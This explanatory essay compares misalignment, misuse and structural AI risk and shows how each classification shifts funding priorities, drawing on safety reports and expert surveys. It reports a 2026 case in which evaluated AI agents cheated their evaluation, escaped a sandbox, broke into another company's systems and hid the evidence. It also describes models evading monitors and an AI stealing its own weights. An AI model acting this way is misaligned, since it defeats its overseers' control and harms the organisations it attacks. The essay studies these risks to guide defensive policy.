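# How classifying AI risk as misuse or structural changes which interventions come first

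## Misalignment, misuse and structural risk defined

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them by cause. *Misalignment risk* is the risk that an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. *Misuse risk* is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. *Structural risk* is the risk of harm from incentives and interactions among many actors, which changing one actor or system would not prevent. Each class suggests its own remedies, so a government or foundation that thinks most of the danger belongs to one class will tend to put its money and attention there first.

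Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision) breaks into a hospital's network. If it was pursuing something nobody had asked of it, this is misalignment, and the place to look for a fix is the way its developer trained it. If a criminal told it to break in, this is misuse, and the pressing question is how the criminal got hold of it. The risk is structural if hospitals and their suppliers, each afraid of falling behind the others, had been giving agents wider permissions than any of them thought wise. In that case, replacing the agent or jailing a criminal would not make another break-in much less likely.

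### The misaligned agent and its remedies

Much writing on AI safety begins with a capable system that pursues its own goal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the stock example of a system that wants many paperclips to exist in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. Such a system lacks what he called *intent alignment*, which means that a system is trying to do what a given person or institution wants.

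"Trying" is the important word. A system with intent alignment can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect, much as a devoted but inexperienced assistant might. Failures of that sort belong to *accident risk*, an older and wider class of harm from systems behaving in unintended ways, which includes misalignment and plain mistakes alike. (Google DeepMind gives mistakes an area of their own, which brings its count of risk areas to four.)

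Misalignment and ordinary mistakes need different remedies, as a real incident illustrates. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, announced a brief on the case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents set about cheating on their evaluation, a goal no developer had assigned. They escaped their restricted test environment as a step towards that goal and went to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence. The panel contrasts this with an ordinary wrong answer, which comes from missing knowledge or a random error and which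 more competence will often fix. More competence does not fix misalignment and can make matters worse, since a better planner is also better at pursuing a bad objective.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes two ways a system can come to have a goal its developer never intended. One is *goal misspecification*, where the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of them correct. The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, where the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

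If training produced the bad goal, the obvious first remedy is better training, which requires people to judge behaviour they may not be able to check unaided. Researchers are therefore interested in scalable oversight, in which AI systems help to oversee other AI systems, and in more varied training environments, which should make it harder for an agent to learn "go to the right-hand wall" instead of "get the coin". Next comes interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal components for signs of concerning behaviour, because a system may have learned to behave well only when it is observed. Since both remedies may fail, developers also want to monitor models, for instance with tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and to limit what models can access and what they may do without permission. *Technical alignment research* is work on methods that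 make AI systems pursue intended goals and that let people check that they do.

These measures can interfere with each other. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising oversight-evading behaviour in training reduces it without eliminating it, and can leave a model producing outputs that the monitor misses. The monitor may then raise fewer alerts even though the underlying problem remains.

How urgent this is depends partly on the definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition, which covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired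 the first group and co-chairs the second, says that the three conditions researchers had long warned of (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it) came together in the Hugging Face case "in a real system, not a laboratory". The case is strong evidence that unintended goals can lead to real break-ins, but weaker evidence about irreversible loss of control, since people did stop it and the panel declines to predict severe cases. The panel's members also call neglected basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. Even in the best-documented case of misalignment to date, some of the missing safeguards were security measures already familiar twenty years ago, such as network isolation and the handling of credentials.

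### When the AI does as it is told

If alignment work succeeds, or was never very hard, the result is *human-directed AI*, which carries out goals people set for it, however large its effects. Some of the danger would then clearly come from whoever gives the orders, which is the worry about misuse. But a number of writers think much of it would come from a less obvious source, structural risk.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), an essay on how research could help humanity through the transition to advanced AI, traces the disagreement to different pictures of what advanced AI will be. In the *superintelligence* picture, one or a few agents have cognitive abilities vastly beyond any human's. In the *ecology* picture, a diverse global population of AI systems includes some that are like agents and others that are more like services or corporations. Dafoe's examples are Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*,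 in which machine agents displace humans economically without any single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's proposal that many narrow but superhuman services are more likely than one integrated mind. The third picture, common among economists, is that AI is a *general-purpose technology* like steam power or electricity. People who hold this view will look at how even mundane AI could change the basic terms of social life: cheaper surveillance and repression, more concentrated markets, a smaller share of income for labour, shifts in military power, and less stable nuclear deterrence.

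None of the items on that list requires a machine that acts against its operators' intentions. Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, whose consequences include urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. The engines worked, and although some of the people who used them had terrible aims, it is hard to name one person or group whose negligence or malice was responsible for these consequences as a whole, or a moment just before the harm when somebody could have stepped in.

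The form people expect AI to take therefore changes which interventions they put first. Dafoe argues that, on the superintelligence picture, it makes sense to concentrate on the groups most likely to build such a system and help them have the best safety expertise, culture and organisation. Someone who leans toward the other two pictures may think the overall risk is just as high, but sees it spread over many more scenarios, with existing social systems deciding much of the outcome. That person will want to involve historians, economists and experts on nuclear command. Dafoe adds that an earlier cause can deserve more effort than the one closest to the harm, and compares policies that reduce smoking with investment in chemotherapy.

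Dafoe treats these views as compatible, since ordinary AI may shape the politics of the world in which a superintelligence later appears, and he recommends a broad portfolio of work. He also admits that prioritising becomes harder once most areas of social science get some weight. The misaligned-agent view surely appeals partly because it yields a short list of things to do, and Dafoe himself suspects that people concerned with human extinction favour it because the route to disaster is novel, concrete and direct.

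### The last step and the steep slope

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued for a separate structural view at a time when people usually divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as faking video for political disruption or using drones as mobile bombs. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misunderstanding its surroundings and crashing. People worried about misuse discussed prepublication review of research and other ways of keeping dangerous capabilities from those who might misuse them. People worried about accidents worked on making systems easier to interpret and less prone to fail when conditions change.

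Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both habits focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then targets that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. The chain is often much longer, and policy could also intervene at earlier steps.

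Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War, to which Europe's railways contributed, according to a prominent interpretation. Mobilising an army by rail required interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide quickly and to mobilise completely or not at all. A government that feared attack could not easily take a small precautionary step and wait. On this reading, many of the decisions that led to war were defensive ones that leaders made under uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example cannot prove that technology causes wars in this way. It does show how a technology could contribute to a war while working as intended and without being misused.

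The example is accompanied by a comparison to an avalanche. A particular event sets the snow moving, but it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep. The misuse, accident and structural views differ on how much changing one person would reduce the risk. Someone thinking about misuse expects that changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access would cut the risk considerably, and someone thinking about accidents expects the same from making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Someone who takes the structural view assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same after any one such change, just as stopping one skier on a loaded slope leaves many others who could set off the avalanche.

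That assumption must be justified case by case. It is convincing where many actors face the same pressure and any of them could trigger the harm. Where only one laboratory or government could do so, changing that actor's behaviour may be enough, and focusing on structural conditions would distract from the obvious remedy.

AI can add to structural pressures. If it improved the tracking of submarines and missile launchers enough to make a country doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the fighting that followed need not involve AI at all. Existing structural pressures can also lead to what looks like a simple AI accident. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected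 the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more and better engineers might have helped, but argue that the pressure would have remained.

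### Which change would have prevented the harm?

A single counterfactual question thus separates the classes reasonably well, and the answer points to the remedies.

| Class of risk | The change that would have prevented the harm | Remedies that come first |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A change to the system, so that it pursues the goal its developer intended | Better oversight in training, interpretability, monitoring |
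| Misuse | A change to the person's motives or incentives, or to what they can reach | Access controls (rules and tools that decide who may use a model, which capabilities they reach and on what conditions), deterrence |
| Structural | A change to the incentives that many actors face | Institutional design: laws, liability, oversight bodies and agreements that alter those incentives |

The top row, misalignment, differs slightly from the accident view that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019. That view traced harm to a careless engineer, while misalignment traces it to the system itself, which has an objective that its engineers may have taken every reasonable care to avoid. Whether the bottom row, structural risk, is a class like the others or a way of looking at all of them remains in dispute. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it a perspective.

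### Similar divisions in recent use

The division that Bengio and colleagues use in the *International AI Safety Report* looks much the same at first sight: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The middle category corresponds to accident risk in the wide sense. It takes in unreliable systems that invent legal citations as well as systems that escape control. *Systemic risks* are those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the two that get a section each are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. (European law muddies the water here. In the EU's AI Act the phrase refers to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm, whatever the cause.)

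Systemic risk in this sense is close to structural risk but not the same. Competitive pressure is the clearest structural cause, but Bengio and colleagues discuss it mostly under loss of control, where deployers may be tempted to cut back on costly safeguards, and among the institutional obstacles to managing risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly has misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as its main classes and puts race dynamics and collective action problems in a separate group. In both works, guidance on what to do about racing is therefore mostly outside the chapter on systemic risks.

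Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and their own material includes cases that overlap. A system might undermine human control because someone instructed it to, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of such control. It would be misuse because a person caused it, but the result would be loss of control. AI-generated manipulation is listed under malicious use, but the same persuasive skill could help a misaligned system evade oversight.

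The old two-way split persists in less formal settings. When the UN panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His co-chair, Maria Ressa, made a structural complaint, without calling it one, when she said on the same occasion that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits.

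### Whose intentions?

These definitions depend on what somebody intended, and that somebody can be the user, the developer, or society at large. For Bengio and colleagues, misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of any of them, depending on context. But if alignment means doing what is good for society, nearly every harm from AI is a failure of alignment, and the three classes merge into one.

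*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on third parties. It has *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everybody it affects. The paper gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, Ted wants a résumé-screening system free of racial bias and leaves race out of the training data, but the system picks up correlates such as name, address and school, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, though in the narrower vocabulary it is a mistake, since nothing suggests that the system knowingly defied Ted. In the second, Mark builds a recommendation system that succeeds in maximising engagement on a social network, and he keeps running it even though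 political polarisation rises sharply. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but socially misaligned because of its effect on society.

Better engineering is the natural answer to Ted's problem. An operator has to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. Ted's attempt failed somewhere in that process. Mark's system did what he wanted, but his goal conflicted with other people's welfare. Korinek and Balwit conclude that such conflicts generally need outside intervention, through social norms, laws, markets or the design of the technology. Their ideal benchmark, from welfare economics, is a system that weighs the welfare of everyone it affects, but they concede that this is unattainable in practice. People can agree on how to rank only some outcomes, so a real system would have to work with that partial ranking.

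Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but with commercial AI those are often different parties. In *outsider misuse*, users or thieves use a model against its developer's wishes. For example, a model that helps a customer write malware, in breach of its developer's rules, does what the user wants but not what the developer wants. In *insider misuse*, the people who control the model misuse it, as when it helps its developer's own leadership, or a government, to seize power illegally. Aligning the model with those people's intent does nothing to prevent this. In a structural case, every system may do what its own principal wants while the outcome is bad for all the principals.

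Intent alignment is also narrow in that a system can do what a person intends and still do nothing about most of what that person cares about. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, gives the example of an employer who very much wants their parents looked after but does not intend an employee to do it. The definition also does not cover how systems that serve different people should treat one another. Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he thinks cooperative AI might be about as important as aligned AI. Two agents negotiating for two companies can each do exactly what its company wants and still miss a deal that would have left both better off.

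## How a risk class is turned into a priority

Suppose a foundation decides that misuse is the main danger from AI and therefore funds access controls before anything else. The step seems so natural that people seldom spell it out. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Placing a risk in a class means picking out a factor whose change would avert the harm, such as a person's motives or reach in the case of misuse.
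2. Some interventions change that factor better than others do.
3. Nobody has the money, staff or political attention to do everything.
4. So the interventions that change the factor best should come first.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Even if access controls are the best remedy for misuse, that only ranks them above other remedies for misuse. Putting them first overall requires more information, because it means comparing them with everything else the foundation could fund.

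If a criminal ordered the hospital break-in, tighter control over who could use the agent would have prevented it. But such break-ins may be a small part of the damage the foundation expects from AI. Criminals who lose one agent may find another that is just as good, so a lot of effort may reduce the risk very little. The large developers may already have whole teams on the problem, in which case one more grant hardly matters. And a foundation does not decide who gets an account with a developer. So the foundation also needs to know the size of the risk, its tractability (how much of it a given effort would remove), how much others neglect it, and who is able to act, none of which appears in the premises.

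Another problem with looking for "the" factor whose change would avert the harm is that usually any of several changes would have averted it. For instance, patching the hospital's server would have kept out both the criminal's agent and an agent that nobody had told to break in. The easiest change may have little to do with how the risk is classified.

Official guidance on risk management fills some of these gaps. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite two examples. The AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST notes that organisations have to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. ISO 31000, an international standard, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. This method accounts for the size of a risk but not its tractability,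 so a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce would take most of the budget.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) links risk classes to remedies more explicitly than most papers do. It sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups pathways to harm according to what would change the mitigation. Cyberattacks are therefore not a separate area, because an attack might come from a hacker using the model (misuse) or from the model itself (misalignment), and a developer would defend against the two differently.

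The other two areas are mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes happen without any adversary, because the world is complicated. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. With structural risks, no single person or system is at fault.

When the areas are defined this way, each has its own kind of remedy almost by definition, but a developer still needs other grounds for choosing which areas to work on. Shah and colleagues choose misuse and misalignment, and they leave out the other two areas mostly for reasons of size, tractability and who can act.

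The plan leaves out mistakes because severe harm from them looks much less likely. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare, and the plan expects it to work about as well on AI. It lists four things that would help: more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on the safety of an action, and releasing systems in stages. But the judgement depends heavily on what counts as severe. A single self-driving car crash does not count, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. A road safety agency, whose whole job is to prevent such crashes, could accept every definition in the plan and still put mistakes first.

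Structural risks are out of scope for a different reason. Each one often needs its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. Shah and colleagues do not treat these risks as unimportant, though. They call them a much bigger category and describe governance as "equally if not more important" than the technical work in their plan. They also point out that safeguards against misuse achieve little if only one developer adopts them, since an adversary can switch to a less secure system. A government that copied DeepMind's list of priorities would be adopting a list based on what a developer can do.

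Priorities within a risk class also depend on how soon one expects powerful AI. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that a developer could quickly add to its current training process. They consider slower research, such as agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason), worth funding too, but not as a frontier company's main approach. Someone who expected powerful AI to take another thirty years might put the slower research first, while still agreeing that misalignment is the main danger.

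Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the areas overlap, and they decline to call them a categorisation. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run a copy). In such a case, they would mostly combine the mitigations from both areas.

Some mitigations address both misuse and misalignment. The plan includes limits on access as a defence against malicious users and also against the model itself, which the developer should treat like an untrusted employee. Monitoring and testing for dangerous capabilities also appear under both, the latter because a model that is unable to cause severe harm cannot do so for a hacker or for its own purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly says in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that automated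 tools for detecting worrying use of a model can address both risks. A small calculation shows how much these shared mitigations weaken the inference from risk class to priority.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the foundation can pay for one unit of effort, perhaps $10 million, and has four options. Each option would remove some percentage of the risk in each class. All the figures are invented.

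| One unit of effort on | Misalignment risk removed | Misuse risk removed | Structural risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Access controls | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Institutional design | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| External audits | 20% | 20% | 20% |

We can find how much of the total risk an option removes by multiplying the percentage it removes from each class by that class's share of the total, then adding the results. If misalignment makes up 70% of all risk, misuse 20% and structural risk 10%, a unit of alignment research removes 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 22.5% of the total. The next table gives this figure for every option under three different beliefs about the shares.

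| Misalignment / misuse / structural share of total risk | Alignment research | Access controls | Institutional design | External audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 22.5% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 10% | 16% | 14.5% | 20% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 10% | 10% | 17.5% | 20% |

If we leave out the audits, the option that specialises in the largest risk class always removes the most risk, so knowing which class is largest is enough to choose the right priority.

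With audits on the list, choosing the best remedy for the largest risk class works only under the first belief. Audits are not the best remedy for any single class in this example, so this method never selects them, but they rank second under the first belief and first under the other two. Alignment research removes more risk than audits only if misalignment makes up more than 60% of all risk. Access controls do so only if misuse exceeds 60 to 67%, depending on how the remaining risk is divided, and institutional design only if structural risk exceeds two thirds. If no class exceeds its threshold, audits come first.

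The result depends on the figure used for audits. At 15% instead of 20%, audits come second under all three beliefs, and the specialised options come first again. The 20% figure may also be too high, since an audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on what the auditor finds. Although the calculation does not establish that audits are a good idea, it does show that the intervention that should come first may not be the one aimed at the largest class when even one option works moderately well across classes.

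Uncertainty about the shares has a similar effect. Suppose the foundation thinks the three beliefs are equally likely and nobody has offered it audits. On average, alignment research then removes 14.2% of the risk, access controls 11.8% and institutional design 14.5%. Institutional design comes out slightly ahead because it is best under one belief and second best under the other two.

How neglected an intervention is also affects its priority. If each further unit of effort removes the same percentages of whatever risk is left, then under the 70/20/10 belief the first two units should go to alignment research. The second is a close call, since alignment research removes another 16.1% of the original risk and audits would remove 15.5%. By the third unit, audits are ahead, with 12.3% against 11.6%. So if other funders have already paid for two units of alignment research, a newcomer should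 pay for audits, even if it agrees with those funders about everything, including that misalignment is still the biggest class (56% of the remaining risk).

Some interventions may be unavailable to the actor setting priorities. Suppose an AI developer holds the 20/30/50 belief, and audits are again left out. The developer believes that half of all risk is structural and that institutional design would remove the most risk, but it cannot pass laws or sign treaties. It is left with alignment research and access controls, each of which would remove 10%. A legislature with the same beliefs would start with institutional design, which would remove 17.5%. DeepMind is in roughly the developer's position, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring what an organisation fears most from what it works on.

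The example favors the classification by assuming that every bit of risk belongs to exactly one class and that no option makes any class of risk worse. Some people worry, however, that alignment research increases the risk of misuse.

### What experts think of particular measures

Almost no real figures exist for such a table. The closest thing is a survey of expert opinion, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). In it, 76 experts judged whether each of 27 measures that a provider of large general-purpose AI models could adopt would effectively reduce four kinds of risk taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and harmful bias and discrimination.

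The table shows, for some of the measures, the percentage of experts who agreed strongly or somewhat.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 |
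| Restrictions on the model's capabilities | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 |
| Identity checks on customers | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 |
| Harmlessness training | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 |

The experts' views give some support to inferring priority from class. Identity checks have 70% support against CBRN risks but only 39% against bias, which typically involves no malicious person to keep out, as CBRN risks do. Support for capability restrictions falls even further, from 75% to 33%, placing them second from last among the 27 measures for bias. Filtering ranks fourth for CBRN risks but only fifteenth for democratic processes. A regulator worried mainly about biological weapons would have good reason to rank these tools differently from one worried mainly about discrimination.

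But the rankings of the measures at the top of the table depend less on the kind of risk. Incident reporting comes first in three of the four areas and sixth in the other, and risk assessment before deployment is always second or third. Third-party audits drop to eighth for democratic processes, but they still get 62% there, the same as identity checks get for critical sectors. When Uuk and colleagues asked for preferred combinations of up to ten measures, the experts picked these three most often. All three are ways of finding out what a model can do or what has already gone wrong, which is useful whether the harm comes from a user, the model or no single source. They look similar to the audits in the invented example.

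Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, rates poorly for every risk, and bias is the only one for which more than half of the experts thought it would be effective. It is a narrow technique that Shah and colleagues list among their defences against misuse, so these ratings don't show what experts think of technical alignment research as a whole. The list of interventions the experts rated has no item for alignment research as a field. An item on balancing investment in safety and capabilities comes closer, and between 62% and 79% of the experts thought it would be effective.

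There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these numbers. The four areas are kinds of harm, and they do not line up with misalignment, misuse and structural risk. Disruption of critical sectors, for instance, could come from a hacker, from a misaligned agent, from a plain mistake, or from hundreds of companies hurriedly adopting the same fragile system. The experts also rated only what model providers could do. Liability law, treaties and public oversight bodies were not on the list, so the survey cannot tell anyone how those compare with audits. (The nearest thing to compute policy, registering large training runs in advance, got between 32% and 46%.)

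Expert agreement also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Even if 91% of experts think that incident reports would effectively reduce a risk, the reduction could still be modest. A ranking by agreement would therefore place a reliable measure with a small effect above a powerful one that half the panel distrusts. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that providers would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. That is a sensible way to compare the measures themselves, but it leaves out much of the tractability problem. A foundation would want to know about the politics of passing an audit law and the shortage of people able to do the audits. Only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry, where they might have had views on these obstacles.

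### From measures to risks, and back

A better answer would be a map that shows which measures reduce which risks, and by how much. Researchers have started on the first part of this. MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy collects 831 recommended measures from 13 existing frameworks and groups them into four categories and 23 subcategories, by the stage in an AI system's life and the target of the intervention. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends it with measures that organisations took after real AI incidents, partly in response to MIT's call for a systematic mapping between risks and mitigations.

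Looking at incidents is clearly better than looking only at recommendations, because an actual response shows that the measure is possible. It is weaker evidence that the measure worked, since an organisation may respond to an incident with whatever is quick or visible. The method also misses harms that have not happened yet. Shah and colleagues argue that for most risks a developer can rightly wait, watch and then fix what goes wrong, but that for severe harm this is too late. A map built from incidents will therefore work best for mistakes and everyday misuse, and worst for the catastrophes that prompt debate about priorities.

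Another approach is to drop the classes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions and matches measures to the risk's value on each one. If the harm is intentional, the measures include identity checks on customers and stronger security for the model. The source can be humans, AI or a combination, and if it is AI agents, developers and regulators need to see what those agents are doing. If the harm comes from feedback loops and small failures that combine, rather than from a straight causal path, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for danger in how the parts of a system interact instead of for a broken part.

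Chin's approach usefully allows a risk to have several characteristics at once. A deliberate attack that spreads through many interacting agents would call for both the measures for intent and those for multi-agent systems, without anyone having to classify it as either misuse or structural. But Chin's lists don't include quantities, so they don't help a manager with a long list decide where to start. Some of the ratings are also debatable. For example, Chin describes CBRN risk as internalised, meaning that its effects mostly fall on those directly involved in the activity, but a biological weapon could harm many people who had no part in its release.

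Chin's second tool, which traces a risk step by step from hazard to event to consequence, is more helpful here. For CBRN, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Access controls act near the start of this path, while vaccines and protective equipment act near the end and would help whether or not the person who released the pathogen had used an AI model. Both kinds of measure would reduce the harm from misuse, but someone who starts from the misuse class would think only of access controls.

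### How big the risks are, and whose job they are

To use this information about the effects of interventions, the foundation would still need the shares of total risk, which the invented example assumed to be 70/20/10 or 20/50/30. The largest recent study comparing the sizes of AI risks is by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers.

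The experts first assumed that organisations and governments would carry on as they are, without adding AI-specific safeguards. In that case, they expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. When they assumed that pragmatic mitigations were in place, the chance of a catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

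Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, is on the first list but not the second. In the first scenario it tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. Since they put all 24 risks above 5% in the second scenario, they must have thought that mitigation would lower its chance to between 5% and 10%. Environmental harm and unemployment were not among the five most severe risks in the first scenario, but they are among the five that remain in the second.

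Ranking risks by size therefore differs from ranking them by how much risk remains after mitigation, even when the same people supply both rankings. The large drop in the most obviously structural risk near the top of the list is surprisingly hopeful, given how often people describe races as the hardest thing to stop. Perhaps the experts found it easy to imagine a pragmatic agreement and did not dwell on how hard it would be to get one.

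Saeri and colleagues describe the absolute numbers as averages of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could push a risk across the 10% line. An outcome counts as "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause that much financial loss. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts were thinking mainly of money, which would help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

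These results also do not show how much of the risk falls into each of the three classes. The risk that experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe (21.5%) was dangerous capabilities, which covers deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and the ability of a system to copy itself. Saeri and colleagues define it to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. They list the deliberate human use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks separately, but concede that the two entries overlap in practice. Dangerous capabilities therefore do not belong to any one class, and a foundation that wanted to start from a class would have to guess how to divide them.

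The experts assigned the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem here, because those best placed to reduce the harm are not the ones who would suffer most of it.

Their definition of responsibility has three parts: who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Combining these makes sense for assigning praise and blame, but when setting priorities, who *can* address a risk matters most, and the answer changes from risk to risk. Saeri and colleagues note that an actor may be well able to deal with environmental harm but have little capacity to deal with misalignment. For example, a data centre operator that buys its own electricity could cut emissions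 this year, but might have no say in how its customers train models on its chips.

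## Misuse risk: controlling who can use the system

Serious harm from outsider misuse requires four things. Somebody must want to cause it, and they must get access to a capable AI model. The model must help them more than a search engine or textbook could, and their target's defences must fail. Preventing any one of these prevents the harm, and each requires different measures.

| Condition | Measures against it | Who can act |
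|---|---|---|
| Someone is willing to cause harm | Deterrence, detection | Police and intelligence agencies, with information from developers |
| They have access to a capable model | Identity checks, staged release, restricted tiers | Developers |
| The model gives them real help | Refusal training, filters, security for the model's weights | Developers |
| Defences fail | Hardening of targets | Software makers, infrastructure operators, health agencies |

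Access controls are in the middle two rows, which cover measures a developer can take alone. That may be why they so often come first. But a foundation or government can choose from all four rows, so even after deciding that misuse is the main danger, it still has to decide which measure to fund.

### What the measures do

Few people want to cause mass harm, and fear of arrest deters some of those who do. Developers add to this deterrent by checking customers' identities, which makes attackers easier to trace, and by looking for suspicious patterns of use. But deterrence does little against hackers whose government protects them or attackers who expect to die.

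Developers narrow access in two main ways. In a staged release, a small group gets the model first, and the developer admits more people as it learns how the model is used. With restricted tiers, a customer's access depends on how thoroughly the developer has vetted them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a tiered scheme for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, for work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically to find and exploit security flaws. Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorised. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, so that nobody can log in with a stolen password alone.

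The tier makes a large difference to what a person can do. OpenAI measured how many of a set of requests about advanced attack techniques each model would carry out. Its standard model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. The same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and the specialised Red model completed 95.0%.

Once somebody is using a model, the developer can still try to stop it from helping them do harm. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Filters check requests and answers and block the worrying ones. Shah and colleagues think removing a dangerous capability from the model altogether would be ideal, but researchers have not managed to do this reliably, and it might spoil too many harmless uses.

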